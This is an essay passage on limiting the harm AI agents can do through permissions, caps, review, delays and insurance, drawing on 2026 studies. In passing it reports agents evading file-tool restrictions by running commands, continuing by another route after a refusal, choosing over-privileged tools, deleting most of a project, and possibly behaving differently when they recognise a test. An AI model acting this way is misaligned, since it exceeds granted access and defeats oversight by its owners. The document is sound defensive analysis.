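The strongest objection to the argument that harm may rise as agents improve is that owners can limit an agent's worst losses even if they can't measure how large those losses might be. On this view, severity is a design choice because people decide what an agent may access. They can start with narrow access and widen it only as the agent proves reliable, as a bank raises a new customer's credit limit.

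The objection is right that people control permissions more directly than they control a model's behaviour. But the approach works only if owners know what access they have granted, if an agent's record on small tasks predicts how it will handle large ones, and if competition doesn't lead companies to widen access before they have the evidence.

### Whether owners know what access they grant

Security engineers have long recommended *least privilege*, which means giving each user or program only the access its job requires. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), organisations rarely achieve it. The paper cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting service GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed.

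These figures don't cover AI agents separately, but agents often inherit the accounts of the people who run them. Excess access often stays in place because its holders never use it, so it causes no problems that would prompt a review. An agent may use that access, as the PocketOS agent did with a token whose powers its owner had misunderstood.

Agents also tend to pick more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that, in a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more access than necessary over 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found the same tendency in many mainstream models, though only in simulations where a few tools could each do the whole job.

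*FORTIS* (2026) suggests why this happens even when nobody is attacking the agent. Models tend to choose tools that need fewer inputs. When asked to change several items, they use a tool that covers everything instead of using the narrow tool several times. If the narrow tool lacks even an optional feature, they use the broad one. An owner who supplies both tools and expects the agent to use the narrow one has in effect granted the broad access.

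Even a careful owner may not see what a permission allows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 31 of them, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets all the code in it run.

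Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one agent can read customer records and write to a shared folder, while another can read that folder and email people outside the company. Neither agent can leak the records alone, but together they can. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations across a whole organisation before deployment, because most existing tools examine one agent at a time.

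Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. This suggests that most owners haven't checked what their agents are permitted to do. They could do much better, because permissions are settings they can look up, unlike how often an agent will misbehave.

### Whether small tasks predict large ones

Suppose an owner will accept an average loss of $1 per payment from an agent's mistakes. After about 3,000 payments without an error, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. A limit of $1,000 per payment then keeps the average loss within $1. Raising the limit to $100,000 on the same terms takes about 300,000 error-free payments. Under this rule, the owner can raise the limit only in proportion to the number of payments the agent has made without an error.

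The calculation assumes that the agent makes mistakes as often with large payments as with small ones. Some failures, however, appear only in larger tasks. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent broke an instruction because the instruction was no longer available to it. Agents can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condenses the earlier part of a long session and can drop the user's instruction. Because this happens in long sessions, testing the agent on short tasks would not reveal the problem, however many tasks were run.

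Attackers are another reason for doubt, because an agent that can pay $100,000 is a more attractive target than one that can pay $100. An agent's record on small payments comes from a time when few people had a reason to attack it.

The record can also go out of date. Nagaraj and Lee advise companies to retest an agent whenever the supplier updates the underlying model. They also warn that a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during it.

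An owner can gather better evidence safely by letting the agent prepare large payments that a person checks and sends, but this is slow. A company that makes 20 large payments a month would need about 15 months to show an error rate below 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take more than 12 years, and the supplier would replace the model long before then.

Owners may also mistake habitual approvals for a sign that staff trust the agent, when staff may be approving requests out of fatigue. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

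### Pressure to widen access early

A company that limits an AI's access bears all of the resulting slowdown but often receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 a year and prevents an expected loss of $200,000, of which $170,000 would fall on customers and other companies. The company would spend $50,000 to avoid $30,000 of its own losses, so it has a financial reason not to buy the safeguard.

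Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. In their model, companies whose failures can spread to one another spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the amount of harm a company can pass on. They offer this as a case for regulation, but they have no data on what companies spend. Courts can also reduce the shortfall by making a company pay for harm to others.

The evidence on what companies do is mixed. Most business leaders in the survey mentioned earlier said fear of errors had slowed their adoption of AI, and developers have sometimes withheld access. But pressure from inside a company can have the same effect as competition. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, actions went ahead without an approval prompt, often because the user had switched approvals off to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

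### What each limit changes

Limits work on different factors, so one can't always replace another.

| Limit | What it changes | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Reach | Harm inside the permitted area |
| Spending caps | Reach, in dollars | Many wrong payments below the cap |
| Rate limits | Reach before someone notices | One very harmful action |
| Delayed deletion | Recoverability | Harm nobody notices during the delay |
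| Separate backups | Recoverability | Leaks, and interruption during repairs |
| Human approval | Misbehaviour rate | Wrong actions that the reviewer approves |
| Insurance limits and exclusions | Who pays | The harm itself |

Narrow credentials reduce harm most reliably when the system that holds the data enforces them. In 77 of the reports studied by Zhong and colleagues, the agent's own software restricted its file tools, but the agent could get around the restriction by running a command. Blocking specific commands doesn't solve this, because there are many ways to delete a file. If the database itself rejects the agent's credential, switching to another command doesn't help.

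**Rate limits** give people time to react. Nagaraj and Lee describe a trading agent whose risk is drifting towards a limit it will reach in 20 seconds. With their settings, a monitor needs about 35 readings to detect a problem with confidence. A monitor that takes ten readings a second raises the alarm after 3.5 seconds, in time to stop the agent. One that takes a reading every 30 seconds raises it after more than 17 minutes. Slowing the agent's trades tenfold would extend the 20 seconds to 200, which gives the fast monitor more time but is still far too short for the slow one.

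The idea behind **delayed deletion** can apply to every change an agent makes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept its own. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without the system, and interrupted users less. The system covers only files on the user's machine, so it can't hold back an email or a deletion on a remote server. Users also lose the protection if they accept the changes without reading them.

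Separate backups matter because agents can often reach the ordinary ones. Git, the tool most programmers use to keep old versions of their work, stores them in a folder that an agent can delete. Among the reports with a known outcome, 40% describe harm that nobody could fully repair, and another 29% describe harm that took substantial effort to repair. These are public reports, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

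Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting limits on an agent. The agent's isolated workspace sits inside restrictions on files and network access, which sit inside rate limits and a budget cap. If an agent escapes one layer, the next still applies. This works best when the layers don't share a weakness, such as a credential that can change all of them.

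### How well people review

Of these limits, only approval before an action depends on a person's judgement each time. Yan (2026) tested approval in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the US who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

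Participants in one group reviewed every action themselves and approved 40% of the unrequested ones. For a second group, an AI model handled routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Accurate warnings didn't help much because people often approved the actions the model flagged.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed everything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which delayed most decisions until the assistant was already working. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

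The stakes were low, and people sometimes welcome actions they didn't request. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the group that reviewed everything approved 32% of the unrequested actions. But a third of that group also approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, which nobody had asked for. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, so the evidence from comparing the groups is weaker than the evidence that people approve actions they never requested.

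Reviewers may make better decisions with more useful information. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request show whether the action can be undone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a request to the agent's earlier actions, because a step that looks harmless alone may complete a workflow the company forbids.

### What a cap does to the average loss

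A spending cap limits the worst case directly, but its effect on the average loss depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose losses follow a Pareto law with a minimum loss of 1, where one unit might be $10. If losses stop at a cap *c*, for example because the account is empty, the average comes from adding up the chance that the loss exceeds each amount between zero and *c*. The first unit is always lost, and the chance of losing more than *x* is 1/x^α, so

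average loss = 1 + (c^(1 − α) − 1)/(1 − α)

The formula holds for any tail index α except 1. Many payment systems instead refuse any payment above the cap, which removes the largest losses and gives a slightly lower average for the remaining ones.

| Tail index α | How the cap works | Average loss, cap 1,000 | Average loss, cap 1,000,000 | Average loss, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Refuses larger payments | 5.5 | 8.2 | 11 |
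| 1.1 | Stops the loss at the cap | 6.0 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 0.8 | Refuses larger payments | 12 | 59 | Infinite |
| 0.8 | Stops the loss at the cap | 16 | 75 | Infinite |

Raising the cap a thousandfold increases the average loss by about half when α is 1.1 and roughly fivefold when α is 0.8. To keep expected harm constant, the misbehaviour rate would have to fall by about 30% in the lighter-tailed case and by about 80% in the heavier-tailed one. The maximum loss grows a thousandfold in both cases. With a unit of $10, it rises from $10,000, which most companies would survive, to $10 million, which many wouldn't.

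The owner may see no sign of this after raising the cap. When α is 0.8, only about 1 wrong payment in 250 exceeds the old cap, so there is a 67% chance that none of the first 100 wrong payments does. The right cap therefore depends partly on how large a loss the company could survive. The company can work that out without knowing α.

A cap on each payment doesn't limit total spending, so a company running many agents on one model also needs a daily cap on what they can spend together.

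### Insurance limits and exclusions

A limit on an insurance policy caps the insurer's loss in the same way, but it doesn't reduce the harm. If an agent causes a $5 million loss and the policy pays at most $1 million, the insured company bears the other $4 million, or its customers do if it goes bankrupt. The limit lets insurers sell coverage even when the average loss would otherwise be infinite.

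An insurance exclusion removes a kind of loss from a policy entirely. Trout and colleagues report that insurers have begun to exclude AI risks because their older policies cover them without charging for them. An exclusion gives a company a stronger reason to restrict its agents, but a company that doesn't read its policy closely may carry on without realizing it has lost cover. Trout and colleagues also worry that cautious businesses will avoid useful agents. They cite a survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance designed for advanced AI.

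Insurance reduces severity only if it changes what companies do. Insurers can charge less for agents with good safeguards, or refuse to cover a company until someone has tested its agents. Trout and colleagues point to two precedents. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. Shared data on medical malpractice claims led to better practice, which helped to reduce deaths sharply.

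Underwriters don't yet seem well placed to do this for agents. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, yet only one in five businesses reported mature governance. Insurers can also withdraw cover when it is most needed, as they did with terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout and colleagues write that this froze construction and grounded aircraft.

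### Irreversible harm and the case for prevention

Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention, which makes an action impossible (for instance by removing the permission), can be enough to limit irreversible harm. Their model also includes review, which catches harmful actions, and recovery, which repairs damage or reduces reach. Enough of either can shrink an agent's recoverable losses almost to zero, but neither reduces its irreversible losses. In the model, the owner accepts the agent only if its average loss over the worst 1% of sessions, called the expected shortfall, stays below a set limit.

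In their example, 0.59% of sessions contain an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. Those sessions alone make up 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss in the worst 1% is at least 59% of $50,000, or about $29,500. The owner's limit is $2,500. Review and recovery change neither the 0.59% nor the $50,000, so no amount of either can make the agent acceptable. In general, if *p* is the chance of an irreversible loss per session, θ the smallest such loss and *s* the share of worst cases that the owner looks at, the expected shortfall is at least

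θ × p/s

as long as *p* is no larger than *s*. An owner can calculate this before deployment. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation the irreversible losses were larger, and the shortfall was about $148,000. The cheapest acceptable design blocked about 99% of the irreversible actions in advance.

The theorem assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee state this assumption and call the result "not a universal law". If review stops a share *q* of these actions, the minimum shortfall is multiplied by 1 − *q*. In the simulation, a reviewer would have to stop more than 98% of them to reduce the shortfall from $148,000 to below $2,500. In the simpler simulation described earlier, reviewers do block some irreversible transfers.

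People who review every request fall well short of 98%. In Yan's study, participants who did so blocked about 60% of unrequested actions, which would leave a shortfall of about $59,000. Anthropic's testers blocked a far smaller share of dangerous commands. The actions in these tests differ from large transfers, and a finance department that requires two signatures may do much better. For an ordinary user approving an agent's requests, though, the assumption is wrong in principle but close enough that the conclusion holds.

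The assumption holds exactly when an action takes effect immediately and nobody reviews it first. For example, if an agent reads a secret, a monitor can report it only after the agent has the secret. The assumption fails when an action becomes permanent only some time after it starts. Nagaraj and Lee accept this, but they count a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a staged change as prevention, because each changes what the agent can do by itself.

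Prevention is defined so broadly that the theorem nearly reduces to the claim that people must prevent any harm they can't repair. Its practical value is the warning that extra monitoring after the fact won't make up for a missing barrier. Nagaraj and Lee point out that trading firms already use such barriers. A system at the gateway rejects any order above a set size, because nobody can take back an order once the market has filled it.

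Designers can also often decide whether harm is reversible, which supports the optimist. Railway's 48-hour delay lets customers undo deletions that used to be permanent. Banks could likewise delay an agent's first payment to a new recipient. A delay doesn't help once an agent has leaked a secret, so the owner has to control what the agent can read.

### What tight limits cost

A tight limit also stops useful work. Huang and Zhou describe the designer's task as finding the tightest limit under which the agent can still finish its job, which is hard because people can't fully predict what a job will need. In the reports Zhong and colleagues studied where agents did harm or someone demonstrated an attack, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. Confining agents to that folder might prevent some of this harm, but it can also block ordinary work, because programs read settings from elsewhere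 and install components in shared folders. Isolated workspaces blocked users from testing and building their own software.

Users may remove a limit that gets in their way. One Cursor user turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Suppose a strict limit prevents 90% of harm but 30% of users turn it off. If those users would suffer the same average harm as everyone else without the limit, it prevents 63% of the total. A looser limit that prevents 75% of harm would prevent more if everyone kept it.

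Participants in Yan's study who reviewed every action spent about 8 seconds on each. At that speed, approving every step of a 1,000-step run would take over two hours, which would defeat the purpose of most agents. If the agent asked only about irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of the total, the share Anthropic estimated for its public API, the person could review all eight requests in about a minute.

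But someone or something has to identify those eight actions. Yan tested an AI model that sorted tools by their consequences. When a rule blocked a whole category, the model missed 14% of the tools that belonged in it and wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. With similar error rates for actions, about one of the eight irreversible actions would go ahead unseen, and the person would spend about six minutes on requests, about 40 of them unnecessary. The test deliberately included difficult tools, so a typical set might produce fewer mistakes.

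A delay is a bigger drawback when the work depends more on speed. Holding a customer service agent's emails for ten minutes does little harm and gives the owner a chance to cancel a wrong one. A trading agent whose orders were held for ten minutes would often miss the intended price. Its owner can instead limit the size of each order and the total position, but this gives up the profits from larger trades.
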